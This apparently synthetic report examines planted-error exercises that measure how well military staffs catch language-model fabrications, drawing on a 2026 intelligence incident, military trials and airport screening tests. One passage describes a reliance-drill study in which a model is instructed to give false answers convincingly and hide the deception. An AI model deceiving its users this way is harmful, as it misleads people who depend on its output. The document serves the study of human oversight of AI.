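# Measuring how well military staffs catch AI errors by planting fabrications in exercises

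## What is a planted-error exercise, and why run one?

A planted-error exercise tests how well a military staff checks text drafted by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The staff are the officers and specialists who gather information, plan and draft orders for a commander, and they now leave part of this drafting to language models. The organisers of a military exercise put a known mistake into a model's draft for a headquarters, then record whether anyone there notices it, who does, and how long that takes. Language models sometimes produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones. The usual safeguard is a human who reads the draft before it goes further, and the exercise measures how well that safeguard works.

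### The ship incident of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the safeguard came close to failing. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, described an intelligence report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN relied on unnamed people familiar with the episode, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its requests for comment.

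The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the Pacific command in Hawaii about a cargo manifest. According to Ynet's retelling, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (such as intercepted communications) from government databases and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product.

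Four sources told CNN that the military then made plans to intercept the vessel. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's article, which says "officials dug deeper" into the report just before the operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. CNN could not learn what the cargo really was. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

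The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's own wording credits the officials. The difference matters because, in CNN's version, the analyst missed the error despite having two chances to compare the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest, first on receiving the answer and again when formatting the report. The officials caught it later in the process, and they checked only when an operation was about to start.

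This is a single case from anonymous sources, and it became news because it came so close to disaster. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that US officials told CNN the military had run into AI hallucinations on other occasions. But even a complete list of known incidents could not show what share of errors staffs catch, because it would leave out errors that nobody noticed and no later event exposed.

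### What staffs do with model outputs

In a headquarters, intelligence officers condense incoming reports into summaries, planners use the summaries to develop courses of action, and operations officers turn the chosen course into orders for subordinate units. A false sentence in a summary can therefore become an assumption in a plan and then a task in an order, and its origin gets harder to see at each stage.

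Language models were first used in this chain to read and summarize material. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that wrote annotated summaries of unclassified and publicly or commercially available material and answered follow-up questions about it. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought such models should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also of making things up. Two years later, models were being used much closer to operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. TechSpot lists intelligence analysis, logistics and targeting as the military's main uses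 of AI.

A Pentagon memo announcing its AI strategy of January 2026 promised to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, at all classification levels. Checking has not kept pace. CNN found that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output, and that analysts face growing pressure to get reports out faster. Clark (2025), a retired colonel who had served as an intelligence officer in several special operations units, gave his warning in *The Dangers of Overreliance* a year before the ship story appeared.

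A fabrication, commonly called a hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which varies widely between models.

The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50% gives 15 wrong answers and declines 15 times, so about 18% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers only 30 correctly and has a rate of 10% gives 7 wrong answers and declines 63 times. About 19% of its answers are wrong, nearly the same share as for the first model, although its rate is one-fifth as high. The rate also doesn't measure how often a model misreads a document it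 has been given, which may be closer to what went wrong with the manifest.

### Why a signature or a benchmark score does not settle the matter

An officer's signature is weak evidence that an AI-assisted product was checked. Requiring a named officer to approve every such product before it leaves the headquarters does make clear who is responsible, and it may well make people more careful. But an officer who skimmed the first paragraph leaves the same signature as one who compared each line with its source, so a headquarters could have a perfect record of sign-offs and still miss every fabrication.

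Some signatures would probably be of the second kind, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that have consistently found this bias, particularly in complex or hurried work, conditions common in a wartime headquarters. It also gives the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Police later called the crash "entirely avoidable" had the human driver on board relied less on the system and watched the road.

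The other candidate is the model's accuracy, since the staff's checking may not need measuring if the model rarely errs. The share of statements that reach the commander as undetected errors is *e* × *m*, where *e* is the share of the model's statements that are false and *m* is the share of those false statements that the staff misses. An accuracy test helps estimate *e*, but only to the extent that its questions resemble the staff's own work, and it provides no information about *m*.

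The two quantities can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 statements and a wary staff catches 8 of them, so 2 get through. The headquarters then buys a better model that makes only 3 errors in 100, but the staff comes to trust it and catches none. Now 3 get through, and the commander is worse off with the more accurate model. These numbers are invented, and a staff could equally stay alert, but nobody can tell which has happened without measuring *m*.

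Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the chatbot as one part of a much larger system. It cites Anthony King, whose 2025 book on AI and war criticises the literature for treating AI as a technology and ignoring its organisational side. Whether a false cargo entry leads to a boarding depends on the headquarters: who reads the entry, what other work they have and whether they feel free to hold up an operation.

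### How planting works

Measuring *m* directly is hard because it requires a full list of the errors that were there to find. In ordinary work, nobody has such a list for natural errors, which are the ones the model made by itself. With a planted error, someone inserts it on purpose and records where it is, so they can tell if the staff miss it.

Military exercises already have the people and procedures needed to plant errors. An exercise control group runs the exercise, knows its hidden facts and feeds participants messages or events at planned moments. Each of these, such as a report of a blown bridge or a call from an angry ambassador, is called an inject. A planted error is an inject placed in a model's output.

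Suppose controllers want to recreate the ship incident. They place a manifest listing pump parts in the exercise's database and let the staff's model summarise it. Before the summary reaches the staff, they change "pump parts" to "centrifuge components" in one line. The summary arrives at 10:40. If a watch officer opens the manifest and queries the line at 11:25, the controllers record a hit and a detection time of 45 minutes. If nobody challenges the line and it goes into the evening intelligence summary and then into a boarding order, they record a miss and know which desks it passed through.

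A staff could catch every planted error by doubting everything it reads, so controllers also track clean items, which are statements they have checked beforehand and know to be correct. A challenge to a clean item is a false alarm, and each one sends somebody to verify something that was true. If the staff flags a statement that is neither a planted error nor a clean item, controllers need to check it before scoring the flag, because it may be a natural error by the model that the controllers overlooked.

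Organisers can run such a test in a wargame, a command-post exercise or a test event. In a wargame, people make the decisions of opposing sides under set rules, and organisers usually want to learn what they decide and why. In a command-post exercise, headquarters work as they would in operations, with their own procedures, message traffic and shifts, but the forces they direct are simulated. A test event is a trial run to evaluate a system and its users against measures stated in advance. The ship scenario would look different in each. Wargame players might see a single summary and argue about whether to board. In a command-post exercise, the same line would appear among hundreds of other messages. In a test event, organisers could give it to twenty teams in turn under identical conditions.

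### The reliance drill

The closest published design is the reliance drill, which Hunter and colleagues proposed in 2024 for workplaces in general. In a reliance drill, the organisers deliberately make a real-world AI system less effective to see whether its users over-rely on it, meaning that they try to follow its advice on problems they would solve more effectively alone. Hunter and colleagues liken the drill to the fake scam emails that companies send their own employees to see who clicks. In a footnote, they suggest "simulated AI hallucinations" as another name.

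The first definition compares how an officer performs with the AI and without it, but in a drill the organisers see only that the officer accepted a bad answer. They must find out elsewhere, or design the exercise to show, whether the same officer would have done better unaided. If the planted error is a false count of vehicles, and no other document in the exercise gives the true count, everybody will miss it, but not because they relied too much on the AI. A fair planted error is one that a competent officer could have caught with the material and time available.

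The first of Hunter and colleagues' five steps is to choose the impairment. Organisers can edit the model's answers by hand or give the model hidden instructions to mislead. The paper demonstrates the second method on GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to give a false answer, explain it briefly and convincingly, and not mention the deception. When asked which disorder goes with a wide splitting of the second heart sound, the model named aortic stenosis. Without the instructions, it typically gave the correct answer, atrial septal defect.

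The right size for a planted error depends on the work. If any mistake would spoil the result, a small error is enough. If speed also matters, someone has to judge how much inaccuracy would cancel out the time saved. If nobody can set that threshold in advance, one suggested approach is to plant errors of varying severity and see which go unnoticed.

The second step is to assess the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows most accurately how people behave, but it is also the most likely to do damage. A drill in a separate training environment is safer but less realistic. The paper advises caution where decisions are urgent, open-ended or irreversible, or where few fail-safes exist to catch a user's mistake. It rules out drills in live nuclear command and control.

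After the drill, which is the third step, the organisers check whether anyone acted on the false advice and repair the consequences. They also watch for slower effects, such as anxiety among people who expect a trick, distrust of good advice, or a move to unmonitored AI tools on the internet, where drills can't be run. A debriefing after each drill is meant to limit all of these. The last step is correction, which starts with a warning and can go on to a course on habits such as using checklists. If many users fail, the organisation may have to change its procedures or, in the extreme case, remove the AI.

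An appendix applies the scheme to military command-and control operators, who detect and respond to hostile activity. They have to combine satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance quickly, with help from an AI system that analyses the data and alerts them to threats. The planted mistakes range from slightly overemphasising a harmless signal to errors with potentially lethal results, so that leaders can weigh the danger of over-reliance against the time the AI saves. In the main civilian example, doctors see planted mistakes during ordinary work, in perhaps one in a thousand email drafts. The military drill takes place only in a dedicated training environment and runs for long periods to reproduce the sustained vigilance of the real job. Operators should find the errors by comparing the system's conclusions with other available data. Those who fail to report them, especially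 the obvious ones, are suspected of relying too much on the AI. If many operators fail in the same way, the remedy might be a mandatory checklist for reviewing AI threat analyses.

The drill needs two changes before it suits a staff. First, its pass mark counts only misses. In the paper's example of medical students checking diagnoses, a student who reports every mistake passes, so one who reported every diagnosis would pass too. The paper acknowledges that under-reliance is a serious problem but leaves it to debriefings and later research, whereas an exercise that includes clean items can measure it on the spot. Second, the drill grades individuals, but a staff checks in layers. The drill would grade the ship incident as one analyst's failure, even though the headquarters and commands that handled the report did catch the error, though dangerously late.

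The drill is a proposal. Hunter and colleagues sketch a randomised trial but did not run one, and they name no organisation that had adopted the practice. Evidence on whether officers notice misleading machine output must come from other sources, including games at the US Army War College.

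## What have military trials with wrong machine advice found?

Military trials of wrong or doubtful machine advice have had mixed results. Cadets at West Point seldom gave up a correct answer because an algorithm contradicted it, and Israeli personnel trusted an AI targeting aid less than they trusted human officers. But planners in an American staff game and a NATO experiment acted on bad material. None of these trials gave a working staff known language-model errors and counted how many it caught.

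### Individuals judging one recommendation

The most precise figures come from *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports a May 2025 experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether they were friendly or hostile. A guide showed three features to check: wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten scored rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured.

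In each scored round, the cadet answered first. The cadet then usually received advice, which the instructions attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and kept or changed the answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong, so they always knew which it was.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had given it to 9,000 adults in nine countries, and the comparison group was the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across the full sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those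 who knew most.

The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the algorithm was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Those rates are closer to *m*, the share of false statements that a reviewer misses.

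Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Cadets appeared to reject correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate their distrust. According to the paper, the measure covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the totals appear to include all the easy rounds with AI advice. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds had AI advice, the total would be about 524, close to the 516 in the results. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as averse. The same coding would hide some misses, because a cadet who kept a wrong answer after receiving advice that matched it would count as having rejected bad advice.

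The gap between cadets and the public is also hard to attribute to military training. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would give with two possible answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to prefer their own answer to the algorithm's. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and ChatGPT spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but they accept that they can't prove training made the difference. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

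The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested ones (8.5% against 4.6%), while whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). In the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to it as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible outside the laboratory. A staff that has heard its model passed a demanding evaluation may likewise let more of the model's errors through.

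The Israeli research is much larger, with 2,015 military personnel in two experiments. The primary paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler (2025) explain on their project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, that participants assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the machine because it seemed objective, or prefer human judgement because nobody could hold the machine to account.

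Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, which he says legal scholars often assume without testing, but he warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

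This is good evidence about whom people trust, but it can't provide a miss rate. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a recommendation that was wrong. Suppose officers approve 60% of false targets that come from humans and 50% of those that come from an AI system. They would count as averse to the algorithm but still let half of its errors through. A planted-error exercise therefore has to compare the staff's decisions with the truth as well as with how the staff treats human advice.

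### Teams working with a real model

The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A staff that asks a model for a first draft gets the advice first, as did a team in a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were on a course for staff officers who serve in theatre-level Army headquarters, and the scenario concerned the Army's Pacific command. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) recount in *AI Command and Staff* that the organisers, wary after earlier games, at first discouraged the team from using AI. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, to propose solutions.

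Donovan's plan ignored limits on resources, but it looked sound, and the players didn't notice the flaw until thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the plan had anchored the team's thinking, meaning that the players stayed too close to it, and that they nearly lost the game because of the delay.

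Nobody planted this error, so the observers had no full list of Donovan's mistakes to calculate a catch rate from. They also wrote about this episode because it was striking, and a team that spotted a bad plan within two minutes might not have been reported at all. Even if this was the only error and it counts as caught, one catch in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 100% for the true catch rate.

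The thirty-minute figure is also uncertain. Wilcox and Metcalf count from the start of play and don't say when the team received the plan, so the team may have taken less time to find the flaw. They also don't report how long an unaided team took to find a similar flaw in its own plan, which matters because people can become attached to a colleague's first idea as well as a machine's. They call their evidence anecdotal.

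The remark about the machine is still useful to test designers because it came after the team had recognised the flaw. Noticing an error and persuading the rest of the staff to drop it are separate steps, so a controller who stopped timing at the first challenge would miss the argument that followed.

Another exercise at the War College, on 1 July 2025, produced an error of omission. Army strategists on their basic course drafted American policy positions after a Chinese cyber-attack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan's output did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as proof that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission by one model is weak evidence for so broad a claim, especially since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. But the case does show that any test that asks people to flag false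 statements would miss an omission like this one. The West Point design had a similar gap. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure what people overlook when the machine gives no advice.

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force held a two-week trial near Las Vegas called DASH-2. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews match weapons to targets, then built AI tools to help them. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the trial, said the algorithm took roughly eight seconds to generate ten courses of action, while the human operators took about 16 minutes to produce three.

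Some of the machine's options would not have worked. The general gave the example of the AI proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. He said a human would have to check the options for the foreseeable future, and he attributed the problems partly to the short preparation time. In a more enthusiastic Air Force press release issued a few days earlier, Colonel Jonathan Zall said the trial "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

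The general's account leaves out how many options were unworkable and whether the crews noticed the errors during the competition or someone else found them afterwards. The second point is central to a planted-error exercise, because the human check worked if the operators rejected the infrared weapon on the spot, but not if they missed it and an analyst found it in the records a week later.

The speed comparison also seems to leave out the time needed to check the machine's options. If an operator took a minute and a half to check each of the ten options, the checks would take 15 minutes and use up nearly all the time saved. A crew under pressure to show how fast it can work has a reason to skip them.

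### Teams given false material on purpose

In late 2025 a NATO experiment planted false material for experienced planners, though the material imitated enemy deception and not an AI model's own mistakes. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that Reality Defender worked with two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the Communications and Information Agency. The company sells software that detects deepfakes (videos, images or recordings fabricated with AI), and Rauschenbach heads its public sector business.

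Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes the set-up, drawing on Reality Defender's post. The planners worked through a realistic scenario with trusted analytical tools and accurate situation reports, mixed with hostile AI tools and deepfakes that Reality Defender had made. They had to tell trustworthy material from false. By the company's account, they repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of one fabricated news video, and ordered military action on a fictional region because of it.

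This appears to be the most alarming result of all the trials, because the correct information was available and the planners still gave the order. However, the account comes from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome, which concludes that the armed forces urgently need automated deepfake detection. The company doesn't report how many planners took part, how many believed the video, or whether another group played the same scenario without it. Without such a group, we can't tell how many would have ordered the action anyway. The company also states that the result was "not a failure of training", but it has no basis for ruling training out because it reports no comparison between planners with different training.

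The experiment also differed from a staff's review of its model's drafts because it used deepfake news videos. A planner who suspects a news video can ask whether the event happened, and may already expect an enemy to fake one. A summary from the headquarters' own system comes from a friendly source, so the planner has no obvious reason to expect deception. That could make fabrications in a summary harder to catch than deepfakes, although video may be more vivid and persuasive than a line of text. Only a trial that used both could show which is harder to catch.

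Aviation researchers studied how teams respond to wrong machine cues long before language models existed. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, describes NASA's flight-deck experiments in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Some crews used electronic checklists with automated decision cues, and others used paper checklists. When the automated cues were wrong, the crews who had them tended to follow them. These crews also talked less with each other before deciding than the crews with paper checklists did. Hay gives no figures, so his account doesn't show how large these effects were.

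The drop in conversation matters most for a headquarters, which relies on several people seeing the same product. Suppose each of two officers would miss a given error 30% of the time. If they check independently, both miss it 9% of the time. If each assumes the machine has already checked the product, and neither mentions any doubts, the second officer adds much less protection, and in the worst case both miss the error 30% of the time. Tests of individuals, such as the one at West Point, can't detect this effect. The NASA finding may not transfer directly, though, because a cockpit has two or three people dealing with one emergency, while a headquarters has many desks and a long chain of documents.

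### Too much trust or too little?

Both failings have contributed to deaths in real operations. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence systems misidentified aircraft. Three people died, after errors by the machine and an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of the opposite failing. By their account, the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Distrust has also appeared in tests. The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier Pentagon trials who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

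The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they counted different things.

| Trial | Origin of the wrong advice | What the organisers measured or reported | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Point (Kahn and colleagues) | Random assignment | Answers changed to match the advice | Young members of the public; human advice |
| Israel (*Black Box Warfare*) | None mentioned | Willingness to approve strikes | Human intelligence officers |
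| Army War College (Wilcox and Metcalf) | The model's own error | One team's delay and one player's remark | No other team reported |
| DASH-2 (The War Zone) | The AI tools' own errors | Speed and number of options | Crews without AI |
| NATO (Biometric Update) | Deepfakes planted by the vendor | Orders the planners gave | No other group reported |
| NASA (Modern War Institute) | Wrong cues in electronic checklists | Cues followed and conversation in the crew | Crews with paper checklists |

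The West Point cadets show almost no bias in either direction by the Israeli study's measure, which compares trust in machines with trust in humans, because they changed their answers about equally often for both. But they show a modest amount of automation bias when it is measured by whether they followed wrong advice. At least part of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from the choice of measure.

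Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that American service members who answered questionnaires doubted the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. But in the West Point analysis, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so an officer can be sceptical of AI in general and still accept wrong advice from it.

The task probably matters too, above all whether the reviewer can check the answer. The cadets had a guide and could compare it with the picture in seconds. The War College team had to test a whole plan against its resources, which takes longer and requires someone to think of doing it. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made people more willing to accept intelligence from the AI, and the abstract says it also led them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That helps if the recommendation is right, but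 if it is wrong, the detail might expose the error or make it more convincing, and researchers can't tell which unless the study includes known errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding.

People may also ignore the machine altogether. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes Australian experiments from 2024 on vision AI, software that detects and labels objects on a screen. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. The Australian Army Research Centre also reports simulation findings suggesting that users may give an aid's data no weight at all, contrary to what most researchers assume. In a planted-error exercise, a staff that never read the model's summary would pass on none of its errors, so its record would look excellent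 even though it had checked nothing.

People seem to be more careful when they can see that the stakes are high. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the AI when a strike might kill many civilians, and in the 2026 ship incident officials examined the report more closely just before the operation. The NATO planners appear to be an exception, though ordering an attack on an invented region has no real consequences. Most of what a staff reads doesn't look like a life-or-death decision, so a staff could be wary of AI strike recommendations but careless with the AI summaries behind them.

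Training is the most appealing explanation for an army because an army can change it, but the evidence for it is weak. Cadets did better than the public, yet the West Point analysis found no significant link between a person's background in AI and following wrong advice. If knowledge of AI were the main protection, we would expect some sign of it in that analysis, although the effect could be too uneven to show up there, as Horowitz and Kahn's larger study suggests. The NATO planners had long experience, but according to the vendor it did not protect them. None of these trials randomly assigned some officers to a course on checking AI and compared their catch rates with those of officers who had not taken it.

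The West Point experiment probably made its participants look more vigilant than a real staff would be, because about half of the advice they received was wrong. In the easy rounds, they could see that for themselves. Few headquarters would keep a model that failed so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' predicted miss rate of 8.3% may therefore be too low for a staff that uses a nearly always accurate model and hasn't seen it make a mistake for weeks.

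## What has airport screening learned from planting false threats?

Airport baggage screening is closer to a staff's daily work than the West Point experiment was, because planted threats appear during ordinary shifts, over years, and in only 1% to 4% of the bags that screeners check. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then logs whether the screener responds. Airports have used it since the 1990s and have collected far more data than any of the military trials.

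### One cycle, from library to record

Each cycle starts with a library of threat images. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Most of the images showed bombs, and each item appeared from four angles. The software picks an image at random and adds it, at a random position, to the X-ray of a bag on the belt. This airport aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

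The screener then has a fixed time to press a button, which counts as a hit. Not pressing it in time is a miss. After a hit, a message shows that the threat was fictional, and the screener inspects the X-ray again with the fake threat removed, since the bag may also contain a real weapon. If the screener presses the button when the software has added nothing, a message shows that no threat was added, and officers search the bag. A miss also triggers a message. On the American machines described in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, the belt stopped and a message told the screener to search the bag. The system records the response under the screener's login. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set threshold must take extra training.

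Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of the suitcases, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that doesn't exist. At the cabin checkpoint, the screener can see the real bag, so the software can only add a threat to its image. Experts can inspect the complete images beforehand, and the set can include harmless bags, which serve as clean items.

### Origins and early trouble

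The US Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990 required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of airport security. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) describes a planned trial at Los Angeles airport that would compare screeners trained with projected images of threats against a control group. Fobes and McAnulty expected the images to teach screeners what threats look like and to keep them alert, because people tend to miss targets they rarely see.

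*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes an FAA experiment to test whether projected threats are as hard to spot as real ones. It would compare screeners' hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections on real threats, projected items and prepared images of whole bags. The FAA began installing the projection system at large airports in 2000 and planned to have 1,200 machines at 454 airports by the end of 2002.

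By then, auditors had found people tampering with an earlier version on machines that scan for explosives. The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) says that operators at two airports had learned passwords meant for supervisors. At one airport, operators changed the setting from an average of one false image in 50 bags, at unpredictable intervals, to exactly one in every three, which made the tests predictable. The auditors alerted the FAA's security manager, but when they returned, the password was the same and someone had switched the projection off on one machine. They advised the FAA not to rely on any of the data until it had working controls.

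A headquarters has the same weakness, because its network administrators may belong to the staff being tested. The exercise control group therefore has to keep its list of planted errors and their release schedule where those administrators can't see them.

Poor record-keeping also limited what the planted threats could show. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the projection data for 2009 to 2014 were too incomplete to show national trends. Some airports' software was incompatible, and nothing uploaded the results automatically. The Transportation Security Administration, which had taken over airport screening, had not done a national analysis of even the data it did receive. An army that wants to compare headquarters would need a common record format before the first exercise.

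### Do the scores measure individual skill?

If an airport retrains screeners because of low scores, those scores should reflect more than luck. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, tested this by correlating screeners' hit rates on odd days with their hit rates on even days. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven. Correlations between successive periods were higher, but none exceeded 0.58. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

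The cabin test was so easy that nearly everyone caught nearly everything, and a few lucky or unlucky bags decided the rankings. For the checked luggage test, police experts chose 64 bombs, and each appeared in eight bags of graded difficulty. A bomb's position in a given bag never changed, whereas the cabin software inserted threats into whichever bags came through, which added random variation in difficulty. Because the tests differed in both how hard they were and how they placed threats, comparing them can't show how much each difference affected the steadiness of the scores. In both groups, pooling more months of data made the scores steadier.

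Hofer and Schwaninger also found that the hit rate doesn't measure how often a screener raises the alarm. Some cabin screeners never pressed the button on a bag without a projected threat, while one pressed it on 19% of such bags. The cabin system couldn't correct for this because it logged a real knife the same way as a mistaken alarm. A staff's flags would also mix real AI errors with mistaken alarms, which is another reason to include clean items.

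Buser and colleagues had much more data, from 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 cabin screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They randomly split each screener's results for a half-year into two matched sets, correlated the two sets' hit rates across screeners, and repeated this 10,000 times. From this they estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation comes from real differences and 30% from chance.

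Reliability rose with the number of planted threats almost exactly as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The formula gave these requirements for each screener:

| Reliability wanted | Planted threats needed, first half-year | Planted threats needed, eighth half-year |
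| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues conclude that about 100 planted threats per screener are enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate stays below 90%. They consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a score can lead to compulsory retraining. By the eighth half-year, the hit rate had risen, the screeners' scores had bunched near the top, and no screener had seen the 728 images needed for a reliability of 0.9.

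Random error in the scores had shrunk by then, but reliability still fell because the screeners differed less from one another. A low figure can therefore mean that everybody is good. Buser and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether these screeners had become good. They may have improved with experience, or they may have come to recognise the test images, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of the images a year.

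A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as a talent for spotting fakes. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners passed 79% of these tests, lower than their hit rate on projected images. Their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in projection score. On a test that an average screener passes 79% of the time, a screener one standard deviation above average would pass about 85% of the time, and one a standard deviation below average about 72%.

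This is respectable evidence that the scores can rank screeners, but it comes from one airport. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a modest correlation (0.31) in one data set and none in another. The covert tests also use planted threats, which the airport's own quality-control team chose, so they can't show how screeners would do against an attacker using methods the team hadn't thought of.

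### How realistic are the images?

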